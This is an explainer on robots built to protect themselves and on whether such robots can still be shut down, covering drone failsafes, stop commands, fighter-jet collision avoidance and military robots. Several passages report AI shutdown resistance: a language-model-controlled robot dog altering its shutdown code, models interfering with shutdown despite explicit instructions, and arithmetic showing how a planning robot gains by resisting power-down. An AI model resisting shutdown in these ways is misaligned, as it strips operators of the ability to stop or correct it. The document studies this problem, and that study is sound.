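# Self-preservation built into autonomous robots, and whether such robots can still be shut down

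## What self-preservation and shutdown mean for a robot

Engineered self-preservation is any behaviour that designers give a robot so that it avoids damage, loss or capture. Robots that work away from people usually have some behaviour of this kind. For example, a drone flies home when its battery runs low, and a robot vacuum returns to its charger. These robots must also accept stop commands, which are orders given by button, radio or speech to halt, power down or abandon a task. Self-preservation and stop commands usually don't conflict, but someone must decide in advance which takes priority when they do. Engineers, soldiers and theorists have decided this in different ways.

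Suppose an uncrewed ground vehicle patrols a track near a front line at night. It steers itself between waypoints while an operator several kilometres away watches the camera feed. Rounds start to hit the ground around it, and the robot turns and begins to drive back the way it came. The operator knows that two medics are sheltering in the ditch behind it and orders it to halt.

The scene is fictional but set in Ukraine. Ground robots there take on the riskiest runs at the front, and they made 31,398 of them in October 2026 alone, according to *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026). They do not last long. An earlier article, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026), cites a unit commander who said that near Kupiansk, a robot that once ran 12 to 15 missions now completes three or four because of mines and drones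 that pilots steer by camera. Builders therefore have a reason to make a robot leave when the shooting starts, but an operator can have just as good a reason to keep it there. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026), for example, describes a remotely run armed robot that held a key Ukrainian position for 45 days.

### Where the retreat comes from

The robot's retreat looks the same on the operator's screen whether it comes from a fixed rule, a penalty in a calculation, or a conclusion that the robot has to survive to do its job.

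A fixed rule ties a sensor reading to a manoeuvre. Failsafes, the actions that a fault triggers automatically, are mostly rules of this kind. One rule in *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4, sends a drone home when the flight time left in its battery falls to the time it needs to get back, plus a margin. The drone keeps going even if the estimate improves on the way. On the patrol robot the rule might be "after three impacts, drive to the last covered waypoint". The rule doesn't take the medics or the order into account. A halt command interrupts the manoeuvre only if a programmer provided for that. PX4's programmers did, and by default most of its failsafes first hold the vehicle in place for a set delay so that the user can notice and override them. In *Is your robot afraid of dying*, Robert Fisher, a computer scientist at Edinburgh,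 uses the vacuum cleaner to show how little needs to be going on inside such a machine. He describes its behaviour as "a simple pragmatic return to its recharging station", without panic.

The other two explanations use three technical terms. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens to the robot or what it brings about, positive for outcomes the designers want and negative for those they don't. A *policy* determines what the robot does next, given what it senses. In a learned controller, training has adjusted the policy over many trials until it tends to collect more reward. A *planner* predicts the results of several courses of action, adds up the reward for each and picks the one with the highest total. Because a planner uses the reward numbers while the robot is in the field, an engineer can still change them there, whereas a learned policy may have been shaped by them in training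 and no longer contain them.

Designers can make either kind of system protect itself with a damage penalty, a negative reward for harm to the robot, or with a survival bonus, a positive reward for each moment it stays in operation. Some made-up numbers show how this plays out on the patrol. Say the planner gives 10 points for holding position and watching the track, and estimates a 40% chance of destruction there. Withdrawing earns nothing but cuts the chance to 5%. With a damage penalty of P, the totals are:

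- hold: 10 − 0.4P
- withdraw: −0.05P

The robot withdraws once P is above about 29. If disobeying the halt order carries a penalty of 20, withdrawing scores −0.05P − 20, and the threshold rises to about 86. A robot with P set at 50 would then obey the order and stay, although it would have withdrawn without it. With P set at 100, the robot withdraws despite the order, because withdrawing scores −25 and staying scores −30. If the designers assigned no penalty for disobeying the order, it has no effect unless another layer of software intercepts it.

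Fisher has proposed a formula of the general form κ₁φ₁ + κ₂φ₂ + κ₃φ₃. The three φ terms measure how an action affects people's health, the well-being of society and the machine's own mind, and the κs are weights that someone still has to choose. Fisher considers the machine's body to be of only modest value.

The last possibility needs no penalty for damage and no bonus for survival. If the patrol robot earns one point for every hour in which it reports on the track, and 12 hours of the night are left, staying under fire with a 60% chance of surviving gives it an expected 0.6 × 12, or 7.2 points. Spending an hour withdrawing and coming back, with a 95% chance of surviving, gives it 0.95 × 11, or about 10.5. The robot therefore withdraws, even though nobody told it to value its own survival. This is instrumental self-preservation, which means staying in operation because that helps with some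 other goal. By the same arithmetic, obeying an order to power down for the night earns zero points, and a much larger argument about capable machines in general starts from this result.

At least one experiment with a physical robot has produced behaviour that resembles self-preservation. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports trials in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, controlled a robot dog and had the task of patrolling a room. Pressing a red button in the test area would shut the dog down. When the model saw a person press it, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by altering the code that handled it. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Survival was not part of the task, but it is hard to tell from the behaviour alone whether the model resisted because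 it reasoned that a dog without power cannot patrol.

A real vehicle can contain all of these at once, with a failsafe in the autopilot and, above it, a planner with its own damage penalty. The distinction matters most to whoever has to fix the robot afterwards. An engineer can delete a rule or lower a penalty, but there is no line of code to delete for a conclusion that the planner derives from the patrol task.

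### What "stop" can mean

The command "Halt where you are" only stops a robot's motion and leaves everything else on. Factory robotics has standard terms for different kinds of stop, and Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* explains them for the company's robot arms. In a category 2 stop, the arm comes to rest but keeps its drive power so that it can hold its position. This happens, for example, when somebody walks through a light curtain. The red emergency button triggers a category 1 stop, in which the arm brakes under control and then loses power. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, without controlling how the motion ends.

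Cutting power is often not the safest of these for a machine that has to balance or fly. The *E-Stop Service* documentation from Boston Dynamics, maker of the four-legged robot Spot, describes two levels of stop. One cuts power to the motors at once, and the other has the robot stop and sit down first. The company's *Robot Services* page recommends the gentler stop where possible, because a robot that abruptly loses motor power drops. The kill switch in PX4 stops every motor, so a drone in the air starts to fall. The patrol robot would not fall over, but it might roll on a slope if its brakes need power.

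Aborting a mission is different again because it can set a machine in motion. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) calls for every uncrewed system to have an abort function that can end movement, a firing sequence or an autonomous behaviour. In one of its examples, a drone is flying a fixed pattern when another aircraft appears, and the abort sends the drone to a different waypoint. On the patrol track, "abort" might therefore mean withdrawing, which "halt" forbids.

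Both orders should leave the machine in a safe state, in which it endangers nobody, but the Department's guide defines that state inconsistently. The glossary defines it as one in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities, while the body of the guide requires only an acceptable level of risk given what the system is doing at the time. Under the looser definition, a robot engaging a target with its weapons armed is in a safe state, "except to the enemy".

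If the patrol robot carries a gun, the operator may want to turn off the gun but keep the vehicle able to drive. The word "disarm" can cause confusion here, because to a soldier it means making the robot's weapon safe, while in PX4 it means stopping the vehicle's motors.

An operator can also withdraw authority without switching anything off. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, Spot takes commands only from the current holder of a numbered "lease". Another application can take the lease by force. The new lease has a higher number, and the robot then rejects commands from the previous holder. Similarly, in the Defense Department's scheme, a human commander can always revoke or reassign control, whether a person or a program holds it. On the patrol robot, taking control away from the navigation software would end the retreat only if that software had started it, and a retreat started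 by a reflex in the motor controller would continue.

Different people can also control each of these switches. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji argue in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that, for AI systems generally, each level at which someone could intervene has its own owner, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The patrol robot's operator has the radio, but a company that supplies a satellite link could cut the robot's connection from another continent without ever knowing about the medics.

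### What it takes to comply

Shutdown compliance means carrying out a stop command promptly and leaving intact the means of giving one. It fails if the robot does not receive the command, does not recognise it, disobeys it, or disables the switch.

Whether a robot receives a command depends on radios, hills and interference, so designers have to decide what it should do when the signal is lost. Spot's software stop allows the motors to have power only while every registered controller keeps checking in on time. Each check-in has to answer a new numerical challenge, which helps to show that a live program is sending it. (Since version 3.3 of the software, users can run the robot without this service.) Lost-link behaviour, which is what a remotely supervised robot does when contact with its operator breaks, can also be to keep moving. In another example from the US Department of Defense, a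 ground vehicle that loses its command signal drives itself, at reduced speed, to an exit point that its operators chose in advance. So the patrol robot may be leaving because it has lost the operator's signal. In that case it never received the halt order and did not disobey it.

Once a command arrives, the robot still has to recognize it as a stop command from someone authorized to give it. Most robots do this by checking message formats and credentials. A robot controlled by a language model may receive the order as one sentence among many, so the wording also matters. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that how readily models allowed a shutdown varied with the clarity of the instruction and its position in the prompt. According to a replication write-up published by BlueDot, researchers at Google DeepMind attributed the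 apparent resistance in earlier tests of this kind to ambiguous instructions. Ambiguity seems unlikely to explain all of it, though, because some of the models that Schlatter et al. tested interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

A machine may also receive and recognise a command but not carry it out, sometimes for good reason. PX4 ignores the disarm switch while a drone is flying in an autonomous mode, because stopping the motors in mid-air would bring the drone down. It accepts the switch again after landing, and a separate kill switch is available for operators who do want to stop the motors in flight. The patrol robot's designers could have made a similar choice and let it reach cover before it halts. The robot would then be following its specification, even though it would appear to the operator to be ignoring orders.

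A robot can obey every order it gets and still make the next one impossible to give, so keeping the switch working is a separate requirement. The dog in Palisade Research's trials violated it by changing code. A robot can also do so without tampering with anything. If the patrol robot withdraws behind a ridge that blocks the radio, it has broken no order, but the operator can no longer stop it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent one score for deferring to the human and another for preserving access to the switch. In that model, the switch works in a given situation if the agent ends up off when it waits and the human answers "off". The second score drops whenever an action changes the expected chance of that, whatever the action was for, so withdrawing behind the ridge would lower it. The broader disposition to accept correction, including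 shutdown, without resisting or manipulating operators is usually called corrigibility.

### Five views

People who have thought about the withdrawing robot and its operator fall into roughly five camps.

Fisher and many engineers who write failsafes hold that robots should protect themselves within limits, because avoidable damage wastes money and knowledge. People who buy and field cheap robots in bulk tend to think a robot should be expendable, and that building it to save itself defeats the purpose of sending it. Machine-safety engineers and the US Department of Defense allow self-protection but put the human's command above it, as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics do. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that designers may not have a choice, since most goals give a capable machine a reason to keep running. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan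 and colleagues, argues that the right design can give even such a machine reason to leave its off-switch alone, and Nayebi later took the same position.

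## The case for robots that protect themselves

Builders and commanders who want robots to protect themselves mostly point to the consequences of losing one. If a shell destroys a robot patrolling a track, nobody watches the track for the rest of the night, and somebody has to bring up a replacement under fire. If enemy soldiers tow the robot away intact, they get its radio, software and recordings. Iran, for instance, displayed a largely undamaged American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in December 2011. A drone that fails over a town can also hit bystanders.

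Fisher points out that an intelligent machine without any self-protection would lack reflexes against collisions, heat and electrical faults, and would not go for repairs. Reckless or malicious people could also break it easily.

Military engineers call the quality they are after survivability. Robert Ball's standard textbook on the subject defines it, for aircraft, as the capability to avoid or withstand a man-made hostile environment, and splits it into two probabilities:

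P(survive) = 1 − P(hit) × P(kill, given a hit)

If a vehicle has a 40% chance of being hit and a 50% chance of being destroyed when hit, it survives 80% of the time. Halving either number raises its chance of survival to 90%. Armour lowers the second number, while dodging and withdrawing lower the first, so a robot too light to carry armour can still gain a lot by moving. For years the US military's requirements manual listed system survivability among the performance parameters that new programmes had to address, until the Pentagon began to abolish that process in 2025. US law separately requires live-fire survivability tests, but only for major systems with features that protect their users in combat. An uncrewed vehicle has nobody inside, so the case for protecting it has to rest on completing the mission, saving money, guarding secrets and keeping bystanders safe.

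### How a drone's failsafes escalate

Users of the autopilot PX4 choose for themselves what most of its failsafes do. PX4's documentation ranks the possible actions by severity:

1. Warn the user.
2. Hold position, which means hovering for a multicopter and circling for a fixed-wing aircraft.
3. Return home.
4. Land on the spot.
5. Disarm, which stops the motors immediately.
6. Terminate the flight, which turns off all controllers and sets every output to a preset value. That can release a parachute.

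When two failsafes trigger together, the autopilot takes the more severe action. For example, a drone set to return if it loses contact with the hand controller and to land if it loses contact with the ground station will land if it loses contact with both.

Holding, returning and landing usually save the drone, but disarming and flight termination can wreck it. PX4 includes these two actions because an out-of-control drone may do more harm in the air than on the ground. PX4's *Safety* page puts the drone second, describing the safety features as protecting nearby people and property, "and hopefully also your vehicle".

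The user sets three low-battery levels. Under the recommended setting, the drone gives a warning at the highest level, returns at the middle one and lands wherever it is at the lowest. This setting also makes the drone turn back earlier when it is farther from home. In a hypothetical example, a drone 3 km away that flies at 10 metres per second needs five minutes to cruise home. With a minute for climbing and landing and a minute of margin, it turns back when seven minutes of battery remain. At 600 metres away, it could wait until three minutes remain.

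This calculation needs an estimate of the remaining flight time, which many drones will not have unless their owners set it up. If PX4 measures the battery itself, the user has to enter the battery's capacity, which is blank by default. Without the capacity, the distance-based return never triggers and gives no warning, and only the fixed charge levels protect the drone.

When a drone loses its link to the controller, the autopilot takes a short time to detect the loss. Until then it keeps flying on the last stick position it received, so PX4 advises a short timeout. The drone then enters the usual hold, which gives the controller time to reconnect, before taking the action the user chose. On long flights a user might lengthen the hold so that a brief dropout does not send the drone home. A separate timer covers the data link to the ground station.

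A geofence is a virtual perimeter, in its simplest form a cylinder centred on the home position. The drone responds only after crossing it, which is too late if it must never cross. The coming version 2.0 of PX4 therefore adds an inner fence with a milder action, so a drone can hold position there and terminate its flight only if it still reaches the outer fence. For a multicopter, the gap between the fences must be at least the stopping distance, v²/2a, where v is its top speed and a its braking deceleration. At 12 metres per second and 3 metres per second squared, this is 24 metres, before any allowance for wind or position error. Termination at the fence stays disabled until the user removes a software lock.

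An operator can cancel most of these actions by switching the drone to another flight mode, from the hand controller or the ground station. Moving the sticks during the initial hold does not cancel them. If one link fails, the operator can still use the other, but if both fail, nobody can cancel anything until one comes back. Taking over at the inner geofence does not switch off the outer one. A few failsafes also cancel themselves. For example, if the drone loses satellite positioning and recovers it during the hold, it resumes its mission, but if it has already started to return or land, it continues doing so.

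The operator's own emergency stop is harder to undo. After the operator flips the kill switch, the motors restart if the operator flips it back within five seconds. The equivalent stick gesture, which is off by default, can't be undone without a reboot.

### Driving back into radio contact

A ground robot that loses contact with its operator can usually just stop, so it needs a return-home routine less than a drone does. The routine can still protect the operator. According to the patent *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots*, someone otherwise has to move to restore the link, which for soldiers or first responders may mean leaving cover.

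A robot that loses contact with its operator is usually designed to drive back the way it came. *Autonomous Behaviors for a Remote Vehicle* (Phillips, Rudakevych and colleagues, 2012), a patent application, describes a robot that stores time-stamped waypoints as it drives, each at least a minimum time and distance from the last. If it loses contact, it follows them in reverse order. It also uses its flippers to right itself if it rolls over. On the patrol track, retracing its route would take the robot over ground that was clear when it drove up, but where the medics have since taken shelter. It would need to detect people as well as follow waypoints.

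Robots that retrace their paths after losing radio contact restore it quickly, but they may not reach their goals. Ulam and Arkin, in *When Good Comms Go Bad*, simulated pairs of robots crossing two military training towns while trying to stay in radio contact with each other. When the robots did nothing about a lost link, contact returned after 140 time steps on average and 95% of the robots reached their goals. When both retraced their paths, contact returned after an average of 80 steps, but only 34% reached their goals. Many links broke because the two robots were passing an obstacle on opposite sides. Backing up restored the signal, but both robots then took the same routes again and lost it in the same place.

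Driving towards the partner's last known position worked much better. Robots regained contact after 69 steps, and 98% reached their goals. In teams of four, no robots reached their goals if the whole team retraced whenever any link broke. If only the robot that had lost contact retraced, 32% reached their goals, compared with 79% when no robot reacted.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a robot with a human operator. In the simulations, no person chose a new route after contact returned, whereas the patrol robot's operator could steer it around the ridge. But the figures still show that a retreat can work as designed and leave the job unfinished.

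A retrace starts when the link goes down, so an operator cannot cancel it until contact returns. Ulam and Arkin's robots then ended the retrace and immediately resumed their missions, but a designer could instead have the robot stop and wait for instructions. An enemy can also trigger a retrace by jamming the link.

### Machines that stop and wait

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions, so nobody on Earth can respond immediately when a rover develops a fault. NASA's rovers protect themselves by entering safe mode, in which they stop driving, suspend their science, keep themselves powered and warm, and wait for instructions. When engineers switched Curiosity to its backup computer in February 2013 because of a memory problem, the rover entered safe mode, as they had expected. Controllers end safe mode by sending commands, usually after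 they have worked out what went wrong.

A rover therefore often protects itself by doing what a stop command would make it do. Opportunity went further than safe mode. When a dust storm blocked its sunlight in June 2018, its batteries ran too low, and NASA's engineers expected it to have switched off everything except a clock that would periodically wake the computer to check for power. Turning itself off was the rover's best chance of survival. Controllers sent more than a thousand commands, but it never answered again, and NASA ended the mission in February 2019.

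Recovery routines can also interfere with shutdown. In January 2004, a fault in how Spirit, Opportunity's twin, handled its flash memory made its computer restart repeatedly, more than 60 times. Restarting is normally a sensible response to a software fault, but here it kept the rover running when it should have been powered down, and drained its batteries. Engineers regained control by starting the computer without the flash memory.

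An underwater vehicle has less time to wait. Radio barely penetrates seawater, and a vehicle that sinks below the depth its hull can withstand is lost. Many designs therefore carry a ballast weight that the vehicle can release in an emergency. Typical triggers are a leak, a low battery, excessive depth, or a main computer that has stopped signaling a separate timer. In some vehicles an electromagnet holds the weight, so a complete loss of power drops it without the software having to act. The vehicle then floats to the surface and reports its position by satellite.

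If the vehicle has an acoustic link, a crew on a ship may be able to override the software before it drops the weight. After that, no command can undo the drop, and the crew has to recover the vehicle and fit another weight. Surfacing can also be dangerous. Under ice the vehicle cannot reach the air, and in a shipping lane it may come up in front of a tanker.

### Dodging an interceptor

The PX4 autopilot has a traffic-avoidance failsafe that can make a drone hold, return or land when another aircraft comes too close. It only works if the other aircraft broadcasts its position, which an interceptor sent to ram a reconnaissance drone is unlikely to do. Interceptors in Ukraine also often approach from behind, out of view of the drone's main camera. Builders have therefore given some reconnaissance drones a way to detect interceptors, such as a rear-facing camera or a receiver tuned to the interceptor's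 video signal. When these drones detect an interceptor, they swerve or dive without waiting for the pilot.

Of the behaviours described so far, this one comes closest to what a soldier would mean by self-preservation, and it leaves the least time for a person to object. A pilot watching a delayed video feed can't usefully approve or veto each swerve. The practical controls are a switch that turns the function off and a command to return to the planned route after a swerve. Whether a particular drone has either control depends on its maker. A pilot might turn the function off for a photo run that needs steady flight, or because a drone that dives to escape could come down on friendly troops.

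### Taking the controls from a pilot

The best evidence that such a system can work alongside human authority comes from a crewed aircraft. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and F-16s have flown with it since late 2014.

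The system continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began, and compares that path with a terrain map stored on board. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It holds that manoeuvre until the jet will clear the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's account in the Air Force's magazine, adds that the system first prompts the pilot and acts only if the pilot doesn't.

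The designers had to make the system act late, because one that pulls up whenever the ground is close would be useless to pilots whose job includes flying low. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers scored each recovery by "time available", where zero means the jet would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system steps in with less time than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention doesn't count as a nuisance.

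The margin between PX4's two fences rests on the same idea. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but is already unsafe because it cannot brake in time. A car moving at speed v that can brake at a rate a is safe only while it is at least v²/(2a) from the wall. A safety system can leave the driver alone until the car reaches that limit, when it must intervene. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and the driver can be a person or a program. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls it the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, since nobody can yet prove enough about how neural networks behave. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes work on a related method with the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

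Preventing collisions is only the third of Auto GCAS's priorities. The first two are "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Hobbs and colleagues list what each involved:

- *Do no harm.* The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery. The system must not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, during refuelling in the air, or when the jet is flying too slowly.
- *Do not interfere.* The pilot must be able to turn the system off and to choose how much protection it gives. It must not act during landings.
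- *Prevent collisions.* The system must start a recovery when the predicted path meets the terrain, and stop as soon as the jet will clear it.

The pilot's authority over the system therefore ranks above the system's purpose. This ranking helped win pilots over, and the off switch itself made them trust the system more. In a psychological study during the system's development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection altogether.

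The override was difficult to design. According to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of 1998 flight tests on a modified F-16, the team at first let the pilot override the automatic recovery at any time. It then found that even a slight push in the wrong direction was dangerous, because an override lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery but let the pilot pull up harder, within limits. To prevent an accidental nudge from cancelling the recovery, the team required the pilot to press a paddle at the base of the control stick or push the stick with 19 pounds of force. These details apply to the test aircraft, but Lockheed Martin confirms that the system in service also has an override.

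Its best-known rescue took place over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, called "two recover" three times from another jet. The system began its recovery at about the time of the third call, and the student's jet levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. O'Sullivan told Shapiro that at first he could not tell whether the student had woken up or the system had acted, but the cockpit recording showed that it was the system. According to Lockheed Martin, the student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, which was the only thing the 1998 team had left the pilot free to do.

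That was the fourth save. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page later counted 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 deaths. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel is about to install it on its own F-16s, and quotes the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business as saying it has saved 13 or more pilots and 12 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's own page also gives 13 and 12, but seems to date from about 2019, so the true number may well be higher by now. Even the laboratory's count of 12 pilots exceeds the ten lives the Air Force once expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life. Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician who reviewed the programme in 2003, calculated that each dollar spent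 on it would preserve $65 worth of aircraft.

This strong record supports only part of the case for the patrol robot. In a jet, saving the machine also saves the pilot, and the system steps in only when the pilot has almost certainly stopped paying attention. The patrol robot's operator is awake and has a reason for wanting it to stay. A pull-up also takes only seconds, and the pilot can then carry on as before, whereas a withdrawal could leave the track unwatched for an hour. The robot can still use the same design, which intervenes as late as possible, takes one predictable action, and gives way to a deliberate command.

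### Giving a machine a stake in its own condition

All of these mechanisms respond to dangers that an engineer anticipated. Some researchers want something more general, starting with an equivalent of pain. In a 2017 paper on an "artificial robot nervous system", Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin graded contacts with a robot arm by how much damage they might do. After a light contact, the arm draws back and then returns to its task. After a stronger one, it draws back faster and further. After a severe one, it goes limp to limit further damage, and a person has to help it. "Pain" here means a signal that selects a reflex, and the scheme doesn't require the arm to feel anything.

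Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio go much further in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as its temperature and blood sugar within the range it needs to survive. Man and Damasio argue that today's robots are indifferent to what they do and to what happens. They propose robots with soft, sensor-filled bodies that can be harmed, and controllers designed to keep those bodies in good condition. Such a robot could judge any new situation, including one that no engineer foresaw, by how it affects the robot's own state. They also suggest tying that state to the feelings of others, so that harm to a person would register as bad for the robot.

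The idea has a mathematical counterpart in homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed to explain how animals learn what to eat, drink and avoid. The agent tracks several internal quantities, h₁, h₂ and so on, each with an ideal value, or set point, marked with a star. Its "drive" D measures how far it is from all of them together:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

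The exponents n and m set how sharply large deviations count. With both equal to 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance from the ideal state. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

Food is therefore worth a lot to a hungry animal and little to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent which maximises this reward over time, giving later rewards somewhat less weight, also minimises its deviations from a healthy state over time.

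Nothing in the formula mentions being switched off, so its effect on shutdown depends on which quantities the designers include. Suppose the patrol robot tracks its battery, which is 3 units below the ideal, and its motor temperature, which is 4 units above. With both exponents at 2, its drive is √(3² + 4²), or 5. The operator orders it to power down, and once it is off the motor cools to the ideal temperature while the battery stays where it was. The designers could treat "off" in several ways:

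| How "off" counts | Drive afterwards | Reward for shutting down |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3 | +2 |
| As a deviation of 4 | 5 | 0 |
| As a deviation of 12 | about 12.4 | about −7.4 |

If the robot only has to maintain its battery charge and temperature, it benefits from being switched off, as it would from a rest. If the designers add "running" as a quantity to maintain and weight it heavily, shutdown becomes the worst outcome for the robot, much as it would with a large survival bonus. They could also have a valid stop command change the set point from "running" to "off", so that staying on becomes the deviation.

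A robot that plans ahead can have an instrumental reason to delay a shutdown order even when "off" is left out of the formula. If the patrol robot could reach a charger first, it would end the night with a drive of zero and a total reward of 5, ignoring any discount for delay, instead of the 2 it gets for shutting down now. That reason disappears if a technician always recharges the robot while it is off and the robot's model includes what happens after the shutdown. Fisher similarly asks why a machine should fear being turned off if it is confident that someone will start it again.

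## The case for expendable robots

Designers can also build a robot with no drive to preserve itself. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, is the best-known advocate of this approach for armed robots. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that such robots do not need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all", so they can hold fire when unsure of a target, and a commander can sacrifice them without reservation.

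When a car approaches a checkpoint at night and doesn't slow down, a soldier who waits to find out whether the driver is lost or has a bomb may die, so soldiers sometimes shoot first. A robot could wait, because if the driver did have a bomb, the army would lose a robot rather than a soldier. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), calls waiting a "first-do-no-harm" strategy. He notes that soldiers also learn to take risks on behalf of civilians, but that some find this difficult in practice.

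Some arithmetic, which is not Arkin's, shows how much the approach could change. Let p be the probability that the driver is an attacker, L the loss if the guard waits and the driver attacks, and C the harm of killing an innocent driver. Shooting does less expected harm than waiting when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or:

p > C / (C + L)

For a soldier who values their own life as much as the driver's, L equals C, and shooting is the better choice once an attack is more likely than not. If losing a robot is only 1/99 as bad as killing an innocent person, the robot should hold fire until it is 99% sure of an attack. But L includes everything lost with the robot. If two medics sheltering behind it would also die, L is at least twice C, and the threshold drops to 33% or lower.

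As evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. These figures support Arkin's separate argument that robots have no anger to act on, but they don't show how often soldiers shot someone because they feared for their lives.

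A better example is an incident that Arkin cites for another purpose. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Arkin attributes this partly to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to fit new information to what one already expects. But the crew also thought a fighter was about to attack their ship.

### A program that withholds fire

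A robot without self-preservation can still be reckless. With no penalty for damage and a large reward for hitting targets, it might drive into the open and shoot at everything. Arkin's design therefore includes an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the software that proposes an action and the weapon that carries it out.

In a collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin briefly describes how the governor works. It blocks any attack that a human commander has not made obligatory, and any that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may fire. In the prototype, the robot's perception software assigns a certainty to each possible target, and people set the minimum certainty before the mission. Below that level the robot may not fire, but it can try to become more certain, for example by moving closer, which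 a soldier might reasonably refuse to do.

Arkin's team tested the prototype only in simulation. It relies on sensors that can tell fighters from civilians and estimate their own reliability, and Arkin lists such perception among the "daunting problems" that remain. If the sensors overestimate their reliability, a robot that fires only at 99% certainty will still shoot the wrong people. In 2017 Arkin thought this kind of technology was probably a decade or two away from battlefield use.

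Arkin has also described robots that use force to save themselves. In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, he and Moshkina define an autonomous robot as one that can decide to use lethal force without asking a human, either for its mission or for its "own self-preservation". The paper introduces an opinion survey and deliberately takes no position on whether such robots are acceptable.

In an interview with Ubois, Arkin said that a robot's destruction "means nothing from my perspective", and that his design starts by forbidding the robot to fire at all. But the first exception he suggested was "fire when fired upon", inside a kill zone and after checking that the shooter was not on the robot's own side. Under this rule, even a robot with no drive to survive would return fire because a commander had obliged it to, and the person it fired at would be in the same position as if it were protecting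 itself.

### Robots priced to be lost

Armed forces now buy many robots on the assumption that they will lose them. US officials call a machine "attritable" if it can return and be used again but is cheap enough for a commander to accept its loss. A one-way attack drone is fully expendable, since it destroys itself when it hits its target. Prices vary enormously:

| System | Approximate unit price | Meant to return? |
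|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones, US Drone Dominance programme | $5,000, with a goal of $2,300 | No |
| LUCAS, a US long-range attack drone | $35,000 | No |
| Magura V5, a Ukrainian naval drone | $270,000 | Sometimes |
| XQ-58A Valkyrie, a US jet drone | $2–3 million (original goal) | Yes |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft, US drones that accompany fighters | $25–30 million (early estimate) | Yes |

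The Pentagon launched Drone Dominance in December 2025 with a budget of $1 billion and a plan to order 30,000 drones in its first phase. The same month, US Central Command announced that it had a squadron of LUCAS drones in the Middle East. The first two Collaborative Combat Aircraft designs flew in August and October 2025. In January 2026, the US Marine Corps chose a team led by Northrop Grumman to develop the Valkyrie for the Corps.

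Low prices make robots expendable only if factories can replace the losses. In August 2023, the Pentagon promised to field thousands of attritable systems within two years under an earlier initiative, Replicator, but it reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. A commander who has six cheap drones and doesn't know when more will arrive has good reason to protect them.

Protective equipment also has to pay for itself. Suppose a ground robot costs $20,000 and survives four missions, about as many as the Ukrainian commander quoted earlier gets from robots near Kupiansk. The army then spends $5,000 per mission replacing robots. If armour and sensors add $10,000 to the price, the robot has to survive six missions to break even, and it must also carry the extra weight. Software that makes the robot retreat costs less, but each retreat may leave a mission unfinished.

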